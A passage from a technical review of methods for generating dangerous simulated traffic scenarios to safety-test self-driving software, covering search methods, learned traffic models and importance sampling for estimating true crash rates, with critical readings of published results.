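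They drew 1,000 runs from each trained solver. With the original reward, the most common type of crash was one where the car had done nothing improper, such as when a pedestrian walked into its side as it passed. With the changed reward, the car broke the rules in every crash, and in most crashes it did so for more than a quarter of the run. In one crash, sensor noise led the car to drive into a pedestrian without stopping. These rules determine blame, but they don't show that the car could have avoided the crash.

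To keep the solver from finding similar crashes repeatedly, they gave it a higher reward for crashes whose paths were further from those already found. To measure the distance between two paths, the program divides each into the same number of pieces and averages the distances between the centres of matching pieces. They tested this with two cars and two pedestrians, counting any approach within half a metre as a failure.

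| Kind of failure | Original reward | Reward for unlike paths |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian comes too close to the car | 25 | 15 |
| Car comes too close to a pedestrian | 0 | 4 |
| Second car comes too close to the first | 0 | 6 |

Ten of the 25 failures pointed to possible faults in the driving software, whereas none had before. The other 15 were the same kind as the earlier failures, and all 25 came from one small scenario.

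According to *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024), other methods that look for individual failures have the same problem. They often settle on one failure, for instance the likeliest or the worst, and miss the others.

### Search against chance

A search is worth using only if it beats random trials, and the evidence that it does is mixed. The strongest evidence in its favour comes from *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026). They worked with engineers from the self-driving truck company Torc Robotics to test a commercial truck planner in a cut-in. The search could change only where the truck perceived the nearest vehicle to be. At 50 metres, the typical error along the road was 2 metres, a limit they specified rather than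 measured on a real sensor.

One study of a self-driving truck compared random sampling, adaptive stress testing, and a method based on a diffusion model, which is a neural network that turns random noise into new examples resembling its training data. The diffusion method generates sequences of sensor errors, keeps the 30% that bring the truck closest to another vehicle, and retrains the model on them.

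| Method | Training runs | Test runs | Test runs with a crash | Average log-probability of a crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 0 | 2,000 | None | – |
| Adaptive stress testing | 1,000 | 300 | 94.6% | −2,870 |
| Diffusion model | 1,000 | 300 | About 3% | −1,491 |

Stress testing crashed the truck almost every time, but in much the same way, and with sensor errors far less plausible than the diffusion model's. The log-probabilities differ by nearly 1,400, which is a factor of about e^1,400 in probability. This is odd, because stress testing is meant to find the most likely crash. The penalty for a run without a crash is probably part of the cause. When Warner and colleagues cut it from 10,000 to 1,000 in tuning runs, the crash rate fell from 96% to 72%, but the average log-probability rose from −5,360 to −2,124. The diffusion model's nine crashes may be more useful to an engineer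 than several hundred from stress testing. By Warner and colleagues' measure, braking could have prevented five of the nine.

MORLOT, a testing tool that uses reinforcement learning, beat random tests when its developers published it in 2023. Giamattei, Biagiola and colleagues (2024) repeated the experiment in *Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* and discovered a setting in the code that made the simulator miss many of the collisions that random tests caused. After they corrected it, MORLOT found an average of 6.15 violations on a straight road and random tests found 6.20. The results on the two turning routes were also too close to tell apart. MORLOT stored what it had learned in a table with one row per exact state. Because each state had 19 mostly continuous variables, MORLOT almost never met the same state twice and could rarely reuse what it had learned.

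Giamattei and colleagues then replaced the table with a neural network and gave it a single goal, to make the system under test hit the car in front. The network caused about twice as many collisions as random tests on two of three routes, but fewer on the third, a left turn. The reward included a bonus for a small distance between the cars, and the network had learned to get this bonus by steering the front car back towards the other without causing a crash. Koren and colleagues' crosswalk reward includes a similar distance term, but it applies only once, at the end of a run.

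### What a search needs from the simulator

Engineers cannot always choose freely among these methods, because a simulator may not allow what a method requires. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) compares many of them by what they require of the simulator.

| Method | What the simulator must provide | Main difficulty |
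|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary search | A safety score for each complete run | Needs many runs, with no guarantee of finding the worst case |
| Bayesian optimisation | A safety score for each complete run, which may vary by chance | Copes badly with many parameters |
| Tree search | Step-by-step control and exact replay | Long runs produce enormous trees |
| Reinforcement learning | Step-by-step control, a reset and usually the current state | Needs many runs and careful tuning |

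Evolutionary search keeps a population of scenarios, discards those that turn out safe, and makes new ones by combining survivors (crossover) and changing them at random (mutation). Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Interpretable Safety Validation for Autonomous Vehicles*, evolved short logical descriptions of scenarios rather than individual scenarios, such as "an oncoming car brakes hard between the first and third second". Engineers can read such a description and generate many crashes from it. In a left turn across traffic, the best descriptions produced at least ten times as many failures as a simple form of importance sampling, but this comparison leaves out the computation needed to evolve 1,000 descriptions over 30 generations.

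Bayesian optimisation suits simulators in which each run is slow or needs a lot of computing power. It fits a statistical model to the scores so far, then runs a scenario that the model predicts will be dangerous or one whose predicted score is most uncertain.

Fuzzing comes from software security, where testers feed a program slightly altered inputs until it breaks. A driving fuzzer alters scenarios instead, and many use evolutionary search. *From Conflicts to Collisions* (2026) first uses a genetic search to find a scenario in which road users come into conflict. It then alters the vehicles involved, keeping whichever version comes closest to a crash. DriveFuzz adds feedback about how well the car drove, according to *Collaborative Multi-Agent Testing for Emergent Failure Discovery in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026), so a run can guide the search even if the car hit nothing.

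Fuzzing requires scenarios that a program can change at will, and companies often don't have them. Practitioners interviewed for *From Research to Practice* (2026) found a fuzzer called AutoFuzz promising, but they could not freely modify many of their own scenarios, which came from driving logs.

### Keeping the hazards apart

A newer way to counter repetition is to move several hazards at once and make them repel one another. *From Particles to Perils* (Liang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called PToP that does this with Stein variational gradient descent, a technique from statistics. Each hazard is a nearby car, cyclist or pedestrian, described by its starting position and direction relative to the vehicle under test. PToP moves five hazards at a time in scenes with 20 road users.

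First, PToP picks a starting arrangement as unlike all earlier ones as it can find among random candidates. A small neural network, trained on near misses from previous runs, then estimates how dangerous each hazard's position is. At each update, a hazard moves by an amount proportional to the average, over all the hazards, of

k × (direction of rising danger) + β × (push away from that hazard), with k = e^(−d²/h)

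where d is the distance between two hazards, h sets how far their influence reaches, and β is the strength of the push. The first term draws them towards dangerous places, and the second keeps them from all ending up in the same one. Along a single direction, the push is (2d/h) × e^(−d²/h). If h is 4 square metres, it is 0.39 at a distance of 1 metre and only 0.04 at 4 metres. At zero distance there is no push at all, but PToP separately moves apart any pair closer than a lane's width.

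After this, another method controls the road users while the simulation runs. Liang and colleagues mostly used KING, which adjusts the road users' steering and acceleration to raise the estimated danger. They tested Baidu's Apollo software in CARLA, with 400 runs per map and four repetitions. Two of the competing methods, MOSAT and GARL, use genetic algorithms.

| Map | PToP | MOSAT | GARL | KING from random starts |
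|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compact town | 23.1% | 19.4% | 18.1% | 21.0% |
| Highway | 18.3% | 15.7% | 15.0% | 15.2% |
| Countryside | 30.1% | 24.0% | 24.6% | 26.1% |
| City | 19.8% | 17.4% | 17.9% | 17.1% |

The percentages are the share of runs with a safety violation, so PToP found about 92 in 400 runs in the compact town, against 72 for GARL, the weakest rival. The paper's headline gain of 27.68% is the relative difference between those two results, and the absolute difference is 5 percentage points. The comparison with KING is more informative, because PToP also used KING once the simulation was running and differed only in where it placed the road users. PToP's gain over KING is 2 to 4 points, and only two of the four differences were statistically significant. Violations also include crossing a solid line, running a red light and standing still for more than 15 seconds, and a collision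 counts whether or not Apollo could have avoided it.

PToP also found more varied violations than its rivals did. The repulsion between hazards may contribute less to this variety than the method's name suggests. When Liang and colleagues replaced PToP's first step with purely random starting arrangements, the average difference between violations fell to about that of a genetic algorithm, even though the hazards still repelled one another. The repulsion seems to have helped more with spreading hazards across the map.

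### When a search finds nothing

Random runs without a crash put an upper limit on the probability of a crash. If sensor errors behave as assumed, the truck's 2,000 crash-free random runs show with 95% confidence that it crashes in fewer than about 3 in 2,000 such cut-ins, by the same arithmetic as for road miles. The crashes that the two searches then found are consistent with this limit. An adversarial search that finds no crash doesn't give such a limit, because the solver chooses its runs deliberately and they are not a representative sample.

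A search may also find no crash because its method is weak. Koren and Kochenderfer ran the crosswalk scenario from 32 combinations of starting positions and speeds. Tree search found a crash from 21 of them, and a neural network with a memory of its earlier actions found one from 30. Tree search therefore missed a possible crash in at least nine of the 11 cases where it found none, and an engineer who had used only tree search might have taken those cases as evidence that the car was safe.

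Engineers can measure how thoroughly a search has covered the possibilities. One measure in Corso and colleagues' survey is dispersion, the radius of the largest region that contains no test. In the earlier cut-in example, tests at gaps of 5 and 15 metres leave an untested region with a radius of 5 metres, and the faulty planner's extra crashes lay inside it. Only formal verification, a mathematical proof that no disturbance can cause a failure, would rule out such crashes. It requires a precise model of the system and rarely scales to software as complex as a driverless car's.

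Like a hand-written list of parameters, even a search with full coverage includes only what the engineers chose to vary. Warner and colleagues' search could make the truck misperceive the nearest vehicle's position, but it could not make the road wet or hide a motorcyclist behind a trailer.

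## How are attacking vehicles made to move like real traffic?

A search rewarded only for crashes tends to produce cars that accelerate hard and head straight for the vehicle under test. Limiting acceleration and penalizing cars for leaving the road prevent the most extreme behavior. But a car can stay on the road and within the acceleration limits and still move in ways no driver would, such as turning smoothly into oncoming traffic for no reason. Adaptive stress testing handles this problem with probabilities that engineers set by hand. They can do this for one pedestrian's acceleration, but not for every combination of movements by ten cars at a junction.

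A learned traffic model is a neural network trained on recorded movements. It can generate new movements and score how likely they are. The search for dangerous scenarios adjusts the network's inputs instead of moving the cars directly, so every path it tries comes from a network that has learned to produce traffic.

### A traffic model to search in

*Generating Useful Accident-Prone Driving Scenarios via a Learned Traffic Prior* (Rempe, Philion and colleagues, 2021) introduced STRIVE, which later papers often use as a baseline. Its traffic model is a conditional variational autoencoder, which gives each vehicle a list of 32 numbers called a latent. The latent represents what the vehicle's past doesn't determine about its next few seconds, such as whether it will turn or go straight.

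The model consists of three networks. The prior looks at the map and the last two seconds of everyone's movement, and outputs a bell curve for each latent number. The decoder takes one latent per vehicle and generates the next six seconds for all of them together. It predicts each vehicle's accelerations step by step and converts them into positions with the equations of a simple steered vehicle, so even a very odd latent cannot make a car slide sideways. The encoder sees the future that really followed and outputs the latents that should reproduce it. Training minimises

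reconstruction error + 0.004 × KL divergence + collision penalties

The reconstruction error is the squared distance between the decoded paths and the recorded ones. The KL divergence measures how much the encoder's bell curves, which depend on the real future, differ from the prior's, which do not. Keeping this divergence small means latents drawn from the prior also decode into realistic traffic. The collision penalties discourage paths in which vehicles overlap or leave the road. Rempe and colleagues trained the model on nuScenes, a public set of recordings from Boston and Singapore.

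### The search for a crash

STRIVE takes an eight-second recorded scene, keeps the first two seconds fixed, and searches for latents that produce a crash in the other six. In each of 200 rounds, the decoder converts the current latents into vehicle paths, and the planner drives among those vehicles. STRIVE then calculates how to change each latent to reduce an overall loss.

That calculation needs gradients, which an outside planner does not supply. STRIVE therefore adds a stand-in for the planner to the traffic model, with its own latent, and repeatedly adjusts it to follow the path the real planner just drove. In tests with a rule-based planner, the stand-in's final path was on average 1.23 metres from the real one.

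The cost for the other vehicles has four terms:

| Term | Formula | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | Σ δᵢₜ × dᵢₜ² | Draws vehicles towards the planner |
| Plausibility | −(1/N) Σ γᵢ × log p(zᵢ) | Keeps each latent likely under the prior |
| Starting point | (1/N) Σ γᵢ × (distance of zᵢ from its first value)² | Keeps the scene close to the recording |
| Other collisions | Penalties for overlap | Keeps the other vehicles on the road and apart from one another |

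Here dᵢₜ is the distance between vehicle i and the planner's stand-in at time t, zᵢ is the vehicle's latent, and N is the number of vehicles. The weights δ and γ decide which vehicle attacks:

δᵢₜ = e^(−dᵢₜ) / (the sum of e^(−d) over all vehicles and times)

γᵢ = 1 − (the sum of δᵢₜ over all times)

If, at a given instant, one vehicle is 2 metres from the planner and another is 5 metres away, the nearer one gets a weight δ of e^(−2) / (e^(−2) + e^(−5)) ≈ 0.95 and the other gets 0.05. The attack term therefore acts almost entirely on the nearer vehicle, and the rest of the traffic does not converge on the planner as well. Nobody has to choose the attacker beforehand, and it can change during the search. Rempe and colleagues also set δ to zero for any vehicle behind the planner, because being rammed from behind reveals little about how well the planner drives.

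The plausibility weights are reversed, with γ at 0.05 for the attacker and 0.95 for the bystander in this example. STRIVE uses γ to set a penalty strength between 0.005 and 1. The penalty strength is about 0.052 for the attacker and 0.953 for the bystander, which is 18 times as high. Rempe and colleagues relaxed the penalty because nuScenes contains no collisions, so a model trained on it assigns every crash a low probability. With a strong penalty, they had difficulty getting any vehicle to hit the planner.

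STRIVE constrains the bystanders to ordinary driving but largely exempts the attacker, whose behaviour matters most. The attacker must still obey the steering equations and is penalised for leaving the road. Its path also comes from a decoder trained on real driving, though there is less reason to trust the decoder far from the latents used in training. Choosing the weights more carefully would not solve this, because the model's probabilities measure distance from ordinary driving and give no basis for deciding which of two crashes is more like the crashes people really have.

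### The search for an escape

A planner boxed in by several cars may have no way to avoid a crash, so STRIVE runs a second optimisation. This keeps the other vehicles on their attacking paths and adjusts the stand-in's latent to find a plausible path that avoids every collision. It also checks two seconds beyond the end of the scene, in case the new path only delays the crash. If it finds no such path, STRIVE discards the scenario.

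The escape search uses the attacker's whole path, including the part that has not happened yet. A successful escape therefore shows that the collision was avoidable, but not that a careful driver would have avoided it. A failed search is even weaker evidence, because it may have missed an escape.

Rempe and colleagues started with 1,200 scenes and kept those in which some vehicle could plausibly come near the planner, which left fewer than 500. Their rule-based planner crashed in 27.4% of the altered scenes, compared with 1.2% of the same scenes before they were altered. STRIVE found a way for the planner to avoid 86.8% of the crashes.

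The study also includes a comparison method that searches without a traffic model. It directly adjusts the accelerations of one attacker chosen in advance, with penalties for harsh acceleration and for leaving the road. The figures below cover the 139 scenes in which both methods caused a crash.

| | Without the traffic model | STRIVE |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's acceleration | 2.00 m/s² | 0.98 m/s² |
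| Attacker hits the edge of the drivable area | 16.5% | 10.8% |
| Distance to the most similar recorded path | 0.97 m | 0.72 m |
| Improbability under the traffic model | 963 | 323 |
| Escape found | 73.4% | 83.5% |

The improbability score comes from the same model that STRIVE searches in, so STRIVE was almost certain to do better on it. The difference in how often vehicles left the road amounts to about eight scenes. The halved acceleration is better evidence, since the comparison method penalized acceleration and STRIVE did not. In all of these scenes, though, the vehicle under test only replayed its recorded path. Without a stand-in for the planner, the comparison method would have needed several hours to produce each closed-loop scenario.

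### Steering a diffusion model

Many newer systems generate the paths with a diffusion model, which turns noise into traffic in small steps. At each step the network predicts a mean μ for the slightly cleaner version, and the program draws from a bell curve around it with covariance Σ. To make the result dangerous, engineers define a cost J that falls as the danger rises, and shift the mean before drawing:

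new mean = μ − Σg, where g is the gradient of J

*End-to-end Conditional Diffusion for Realistic and Controllable Visual Traffic Scenario Generation* (2026) gives the rule in this form. Other papers define J as a score to increase, so the minus sign becomes a plus. After each adjustment towards danger, the next denoising step moves the paths back towards ordinary traffic. Engineers can also replace one cost function with another without retraining the network.

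In *LD-Scene* (Peng, Xie and colleagues, 2025), a language model writes the code for the attack cost from a user's request, such as a collision while overtaking at high speed. This cost guides a diffusion model that works on the latents of a STRIVE-style autoencoder. Full guidance raised the share of scenes in which the chosen attacker hit a rule-based planner from 1.3% to 40.8%. The attacker left the road in 11.4% of scenes without guidance and 12.5% with it, so most of the off-road driving came from the traffic model, not the attack.

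In the same tests, STRIVE caused collisions in 22.7% of scenes, and its attackers left the road in 18.9%. LD-Scene looks better on both measures, but its attackers accelerated about one and a half times as hard as STRIVE's and hit a third vehicle in 4.9% of scenes, compared with 0.9% for STRIVE. LD-Scene also generates ten candidates for each scene and keeps the one that best satisfies its cost function.

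The engineer chooses how hard to push. Phoolari, Kara and colleagues (2026) measured how this choice affects realism in *Proposal-Conditioned Latent Diffusion for Closed-Loop Traffic Scenario Generation*. They ran the same 100 scenarios at three strengths. The last column compares the accelerations and jerks (changes in acceleration) of the generated traffic with those of real traffic, and lower values mean a closer match.

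| Guidance | Attacker hits the vehicle under test | Attacker leaves the road | Difference from real motion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 18.9% | 2.8% | 0.53 |
| Medium | 33.6% | 3.9% | 0.58 |
| Strong | 47.8% | 5.8% | 0.66 |

In a separate test, they guided the traffic towards safer driving. The share of vehicles in collisions fell from 4.8% to 4.0%, but the difference from real motion rose from 0.46 to 0.51. Guiding a model away from what it has learned seems to make its traffic somewhat less plausible, even when the aim is safer driving. Stronger attacks also don't always cause more crashes. When Peng and colleagues went from medium to strong attacks, collisions fell from 40.8% to 39.3%, while off-road driving rose from 12.5% to 14.5%.

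The choice of cost function matters as well as its strength. In *One Diffusion Model, Two Roles*, Pal, Kumar and colleagues (2026) point out that a cost based on time-to-collision still tends to aim the attacker at the current position of the vehicle under test, which leads to abrupt or unavoidable crashes. They instead compare the attacker's position at each moment with the position the vehicle under test will reach a little later. With a one-second lead, the attacker heads for a point that the vehicle under test will reach a second after it, which leaves that vehicle some time to respond. They do not report results with and without the lead, so its benefit is unmeasured.

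For motorway scenes, Pal and colleagues use one cost function that rewards the attacker for moving to the centre of the other car's lane and another that rewards it for slowing down smoothly. Neither includes a term for crashing, so whether a crash follows depends on the other car's planner. In 25 hand-picked scenes that combined the two manoeuvres, the rate of collisions that were the planner's fault rose from 4% to 23% for one planner and 26% for another. The attacks also reversed which of the two planners scored higher.

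*Safety-Critical Traffic Simulation with Adversarial Transfer of Driving Intentions* (Huang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) separates planning the attack from generating the driving more completely. Its system, IntSim, first computes a rough path that meets the vehicle under test, stays on the road and keeps to physical limits, preferring accelerations and jerks that are common among human drivers. It then keeps only the path's end point, and a motion model trained on real driving generates a new path to it. This avoids STRIVE's slow search through latents, but the motion model was trained on ordinary trips and may have few relevant examples to draw on for a destination no driver would choose.

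### A retest on shared scenes

*RiskFlow* (Li, Lan and colleagues, 2026) tested STRIVE and several other methods on the same 100 nuScenes scenes. STRIVE had the highest collision score whether the program controlled two vehicles or ten, but its realism score fell from 0.62 with two to 0.14 with ten. The paper's new system generates all the accelerations and turns in a single step and applies the attack only to the finished result. It had the best realism score in each setting, from 0.92 down to 0.58. It took 49 seconds per scene, compared with almost four minutes for one diffusion method and 18 minutes for another.

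Both scores are easy to misread. Half of the realism score measures distance from the recorded paths, and an attacker has to leave its recorded path to attack. The collision score counts a scene if any two vehicles touch, even if neither is the vehicle under test. With five controlled vehicles, adding the attack cost to a plain diffusion model lowered the share of scenes with a collision from 48% to 33%, so many of the collisions counted were probably mistakes in the generated traffic, unrelated to any attack.

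### Choosing among likely moves

*SaFeR* (Cui, Liang and colleagues, 2026) sets a fixed limit on how unusual each of the attacker's moves can be. Its traffic model works like a language model, but predicts movements instead of words. Each "motion token" combines one of 63 accelerations with one of 63 turning rates, giving 3,969 tokens. Twice a second, the model assigns every token a probability, and SaFeR limits the attacker to the 20 most probable.

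A second network estimates a number V for the situation each token would lead to. If V is above zero, the vehicle under test could no longer avoid a crash however well it drove. SaFeR picks the token with the lowest loss:

- the distance between the two vehicles, if V is zero or less
- V + 50, if V is above zero

Suppose three tokens would put the attacker 6, 4 and 2 metres away, with V values of −0.8, −0.1 and 3. Their losses are 6, 4 and 53, so SaFeR chooses the second token, which has the lowest loss. This brings the attacker as close as it can get while the other vehicle can still avoid a collision.

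Cui and colleagues tested each scenario twice, on 1,000 scenes from Waymo's public motion data. In the first test, the vehicle under test replayed its recorded path, and they counted how often the attacker hit it. In the second, a planner that could react drove the vehicle, and they counted how often the vehicle came through safely. The last two columns show how far the attacker's speeds and accelerations differ from real ones.

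| Tokens allowed | Hits the replayed car | Reacting planner copes | Difference in speed | Difference in acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20.3% | 90.1% | 0.153 | 0.471 |
| 20 | 76.1% | 86.5% | 0.161 | 0.499 |
| 50 | 79.4% | 81.7% | 0.495 | 0.630 |
| 100 | 80.5% | 80.1% | 0.517 | 0.796 |

Increasing the number of tokens from 10 to 20 makes the attack work with almost no loss of realism. Going from 20 to 50 raises the collision rate by only three percentage points and triples the difference in speed. The best setting is unlikely to be so sharply defined for other models or maps, though SaFeR did about as well on a second dataset with 20 tokens. When Cui and colleagues removed the limit on V, the rate of collisions with the replayed car rose to 82.7%, but the reacting planner handled only 52.7% of scenarios. ADV-BMT, the most aggressive of four rival methods, hit the replayed car in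 91.5% of scenarios, and the planner handled 32.4%.

The 76% is therefore a collision rate against a car that cannot brake, so it is not comparable to STRIVE's 27.4%, which was measured against a planner that can. The planner in the second test also drove in a third of the simulated encounters used to train the V network, which may make the result look better than it should. Limiting how unlikely each move can be still allows the whole path to be far more unlikely. If every chosen move is five times less likely than a typical one, after eight seconds, or 16 choices, the path is roughly 5¹⁶, or 150 billion, times less likely than a typical path.

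### Learning from near misses

All these systems take a model of ordinary traffic and steer it towards dangerous situations. In *Conditional Flow-VAE for Safety-Critical Traffic Scenario Generation*, Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) at Waabi, a self-driving company, instead address the shortage of data on dangerous driving. They found about 500 real scenes in driving logs with events such as abrupt cut-ins and hard braking, and added about 10,000 simulated scenes in which one scripted car cuts in or brakes hard.

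They first trained an autoencoder much like STRIVE's on ordinary and dangerous scenes together, then froze it. A second network, the flow model, learned to carry latents from the ordinary region to the dangerous one. For a starting latent Z₀ from the prior and a latent Z₁ that encodes a dangerous scene, training uses points on the straight line between them:

Zₜ = (1 − t) × Z₀ + t × Z₁

At each point the network learns to predict the direction of travel, Z₁ − Z₀. To generate a scenario, the program takes the latents of an ordinary scene and follows the predicted directions from t = 0 to t = 1. Stopping halfway gives a milder version, so t controls how dangerous the scenario is. The method uses no attack cost, and nobody has to choose which car will drive dangerously.

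Gong and colleagues compared the methods on about 100 real dangerous scenes, the fifth of the set that they had held back for testing. They counted a near miss when the smallest time-to-collision with the vehicle ahead fell below three seconds.

| | Near misses | Vehicles in collisions | Distance from the recorded path | Difference in acceleration | Difference in jerk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder alone | 22.9% | 0.7% | 5.71 | 0.101 | 0.017 |
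| Autoencoder trained only on dangerous scenes | 31.2% | 0.8% | 7.32 | 0.136 | 0.019 |
| STRIVE | 30.2% | 7.0% | 7.22 | 0.151 | 0.013 |
| Flow model | 45.8% | 1.6% | 6.51 | 0.131 | 0.021 |

The flow model produced about 50% more near misses than STRIVE, with far fewer collisions and more realistic acceleration, but less realistic jerk. The comparison favors the flow model because it counts collisions as a fault, while STRIVE is designed to cause them. The near-miss figures are also hard to reconcile with another result in the paper. The median minimum time-to-collision is below three seconds for three of the four methods, which should mean that at least half of their scenes were near misses.

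Mixing simulated scenes with real ones helped. A flow model trained only on real dangerous scenes produced near misses in 35.4% of cases, and one trained only on simulated scenes did so in 39.5%, while mixtures with 40% or 60% real scenes reached 58.3%. But the model can only learn the kinds of danger in its data, which here are mostly cut-ins and hard braking and still include no collisions. By contrast, STRIVE's most common crash was head-on, a type nobody had scripted or looked for in the logs. It was common partly because STRIVE's rule-based planner could not leave its lane.

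## How can tests full of danger give a true crash rate?

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, got two very different crash figures for the same driving software. They ran Autoware.Universe, an open-source program, in a simulated copy of Mcity, the University of Michigan's test town. In tests where a pedestrian crossed away from a crosswalk, the software hit the pedestrian 79% of the time. When the software drove laps through traffic, they estimated 0.003 crashes per mile, or about one every 330 miles.

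Liu and colleagues chose the pedestrian's speed and starting distance and deliberately sampled the difficult cases more densely, so the 79% isn't a risk estimate. Easier cases would have lowered the percentage without any change to the software. The same is true of the 82% collision rate in ScenGE's scenarios and of any other crash count from adversarial tests.

The second figure is meant to hold for ordinary traffic, even though the simulated drivers in those laps did dangerous things far more often than real drivers do. Importance sampling corrects for this difference.

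### Weighting the crashes

Suppose a pedestrian steps out from behind one parked van in 10,000, and a car hits one in five of these pedestrians. Its true crash rate is 1 in 50,000 vans, and engineers would have to simulate more than a million ordinary vans to get even a rough estimate. Instead they make a pedestrian step out at every second van. In 1,000 tests, 500 pedestrians step out and the car hits about 100. Because the test made these pedestrians 5,000 times as common as they are on the street, each crash counts as 1/5,000 of a crash:

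100 × (1/5,000) / 1,000 = 0.00002, or 1 in 50,000

The general version works the same way. Let x be everything the background agents do in one test, P(x) its probability in natural traffic, and q(x) its probability in the dangerous test. C(x) is 1 if the vehicle under test crashes and 0 if it doesn't. The true crash rate μ is

μ = Σ C(x) × P(x) = Σ C(x) × [P(x) / q(x)] × q(x)

The second sum only multiplies and divides by q(x), but it is now an average over tests drawn from q. Engineers can therefore run n dangerous tests and compute

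estimate = (1/n) × Σ C(xᵢ) × W(xᵢ), with weight W(x) = P(x) / q(x)

The estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions of the whole test would be μ. This holds for any q that gives some probability to every crash that natural traffic can produce.

The choice of q affects how much estimates vary. In *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation*, Corso, Kim and colleagues (2022) describe the ideal q, which draws only crashes, each in proportion to its natural probability. Every weight would then equal μ, and a single test would give the exact answer. Nobody can do this, because it requires knowing μ beforehand. But a good sampler approximates it by producing every kind of crash in roughly its natural proportion, whereas adaptive stress testing tends to return one kind repeatedly. If tests are drawn at their natural frequency, without weighting, a failure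 with a probability of one in a billion takes about 10¹¹ tests to measure to within 10%.

### Why the weights get out of hand

In traffic, many vehicles each make a decision at every time step. The weight of a whole test is the product of the ratios for all these decisions:

W = Π P(manoeuvre | situation) / q(manoeuvre | situation)

When a test alters every decision a little, the product can become extremely small or large. Most crashes then get almost no weight, and a rare few get an enormous one. Until one of those rare crashes occurs, the estimate looks stable but is too low.

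Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021), in *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, use a known lower limit on the variance from a single test:

variance ≥ μ² × (e^D − 1)

D is the KL divergence between the ideal q and the q in use. It adds up over vehicles and time steps, so the variance can grow exponentially with both. Say eight cars make 20 decisions each, and each decision adds 0.1 to D. Then D is 16, and the variance is at least about 9 million times μ². Tests in natural traffic have a variance of about μ, which is 6 million times μ² if the crash rate is one in six million. In that case, this importance sampling would do worse than simulating natural traffic.

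### One attacker at a time

Feng and colleagues (2021) solve this by altering very few of the simulated drivers' decisions. They built a model of natural traffic from recordings of instrumented cars on Michigan highways. Once a second, every simulated driver picks one of 33 manoeuvres: a lane change to the left or right, or one of 31 accelerations. The probability of each manoeuvre is how often recorded drivers chose it in similar situations.

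The testing program then scores each manoeuvre open to each nearby car:

criticality = chance that a driver would do this × chance of a crash if one did

The traffic model supplies the first factor. The second factor is partly a guess, because the testers treat the software as a black box and estimate its behavior with a surrogate, a simple driving model that stands in for it. The car with the highest total criticality becomes the attacker for that second, and the other cars drive naturally. If every car's criticality is zero, there is no attacker.

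Even the attacker often drives naturally. With probability ε it picks a manoeuvre at its natural frequency, and otherwise it picks in proportion to criticality. Suppose the attacker could cut in (natural chance 0.001, crash chance 0.1) or brake hard (0.0001 and 0.5). The criticalities are 0.0001 and 0.00005, so two attacks in three are cut-ins. With ε = 0.5,

q(cut-in) = 0.5 × 0.001 + 0.5 × 2/3 ≈ 0.334, and the weight is 0.001 / 0.334 ≈ 0.003

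If the attacker does something harmless instead, the weight is 1 / 0.5 = 2. All the other cars have a ratio of exactly 1, so they don't change the product. In Feng and colleagues' highway tests, the program altered about six of the more than 350 decisions made per mile near the vehicle under test, or roughly 1.6%.

They tried this on two driving programs and counted how many 400-metre tests it took to measure the crash rate to within 30% with 90% confidence. A rule-based program needed 87,400 tests instead of 43.9 million. A program trained by reinforcement learning needed 23,200 instead of 141 million, a 6,000-fold reduction. These reductions depend a good deal on ε and on luck. In repeated trials, the second program needed an average of 2,270 to 9,400 tests, depending on ε.

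The method has trouble with long trips because the factors of two from harmless decisions multiply. A 400-metre test contains one or two altered decisions. At the same rate, a 25-kilometre commute would contain about 100, and if all of them were harmless, their factors would multiply to 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰.

### Learning when to attack

In 2023 Feng and colleagues replaced the fixed ε with a neural network. At each critical moment, the network takes the cars' positions and speeds as input and sets the probability of an attack. If that probability is 0.001, a harmless choice has a weight of about 1.001, so a network that makes attacks likely only at the right moments can keep the weights from growing too large over a long trip.

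As with their crash-seeking network, they trained it only on critical moments, when a background car's choice could noticeably change the chance of a crash. They linked these moments so that the result of a test passes back from each to the previous one. In 400-metre tests on a two-lane highway, this excluded 99.78% of time steps from training.

A network rewarded for crashes would learn to attack constantly, which is no use for measuring risk. The reward here is

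r(x) = −C(x) × W(x) × W_b(x)

W is the weight under the network's own traffic, and W_b is the weight under the traffic that produced the training data. The formula comes directly from the variance. For one test the variance is the average of C × W², minus μ². The network cannot change μ, so it has to make the average of C × W² small. Since the training tests come from a different distribution, q_b, each one needs a correction of q / q_b, and

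W² × q / q_b = W × (P / q) × (q / q_b) = W × W_b

The network scores zero for a test without a crash and receives a penalty for a test with one. The penalty is larger the less likely the network makes that crash relative to natural traffic.

The reward penalises crashes even though the system is built to produce them. This works because the training traffic is fixed, with an attack 1% of the time at critical moments, so the network cannot reduce the penalty by preventing crashes. When Feng and colleagues used the network to generate its own training traffic, it could reduce the penalty by no longer producing the crashes with the largest weights, and the resulting test underestimated the crash rate.

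### Working the numbers

The main experiment used the two-lane highway and 400-metre tests.

| | Natural traffic | Generated traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Tests run | 234 million | 3.15 million |
| Crashes per test, unweighted | 1.58 × 10⁻⁷ | 3.21 × 10⁻³ |
| Tests needed for a 30% margin | 1.9 × 10⁸ | 9.1 × 10⁴ |

For the two crash rates to agree, the average weight on a crash must be

1.58 × 10⁻⁷ / 3.21 × 10⁻³ ≈ 4.9 × 10⁻⁵

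so each generated crash counts as about one twenty-thousandth of a real one.

The last row depends on the margin of error. A 90% confidence interval extends 1.645 standard errors to each side, and in natural traffic the standard error of a small crash rate p after n tests is √(p/n). Setting 1.645 × √(p/n) equal to 0.3 × p gives

n = (1.645 / 0.3)² / p ≈ 30 / (1.58 × 10⁻⁷) ≈ 1.9 × 10⁸

Engineers have to wait for about 30 crashes. The generated traffic needs about 2,100 times fewer tests. Its 91,000 tests contain about 290 crashes, but 30 would be enough if every crash had the same weight. The uneven weights therefore still increase the number of tests needed about tenfold.

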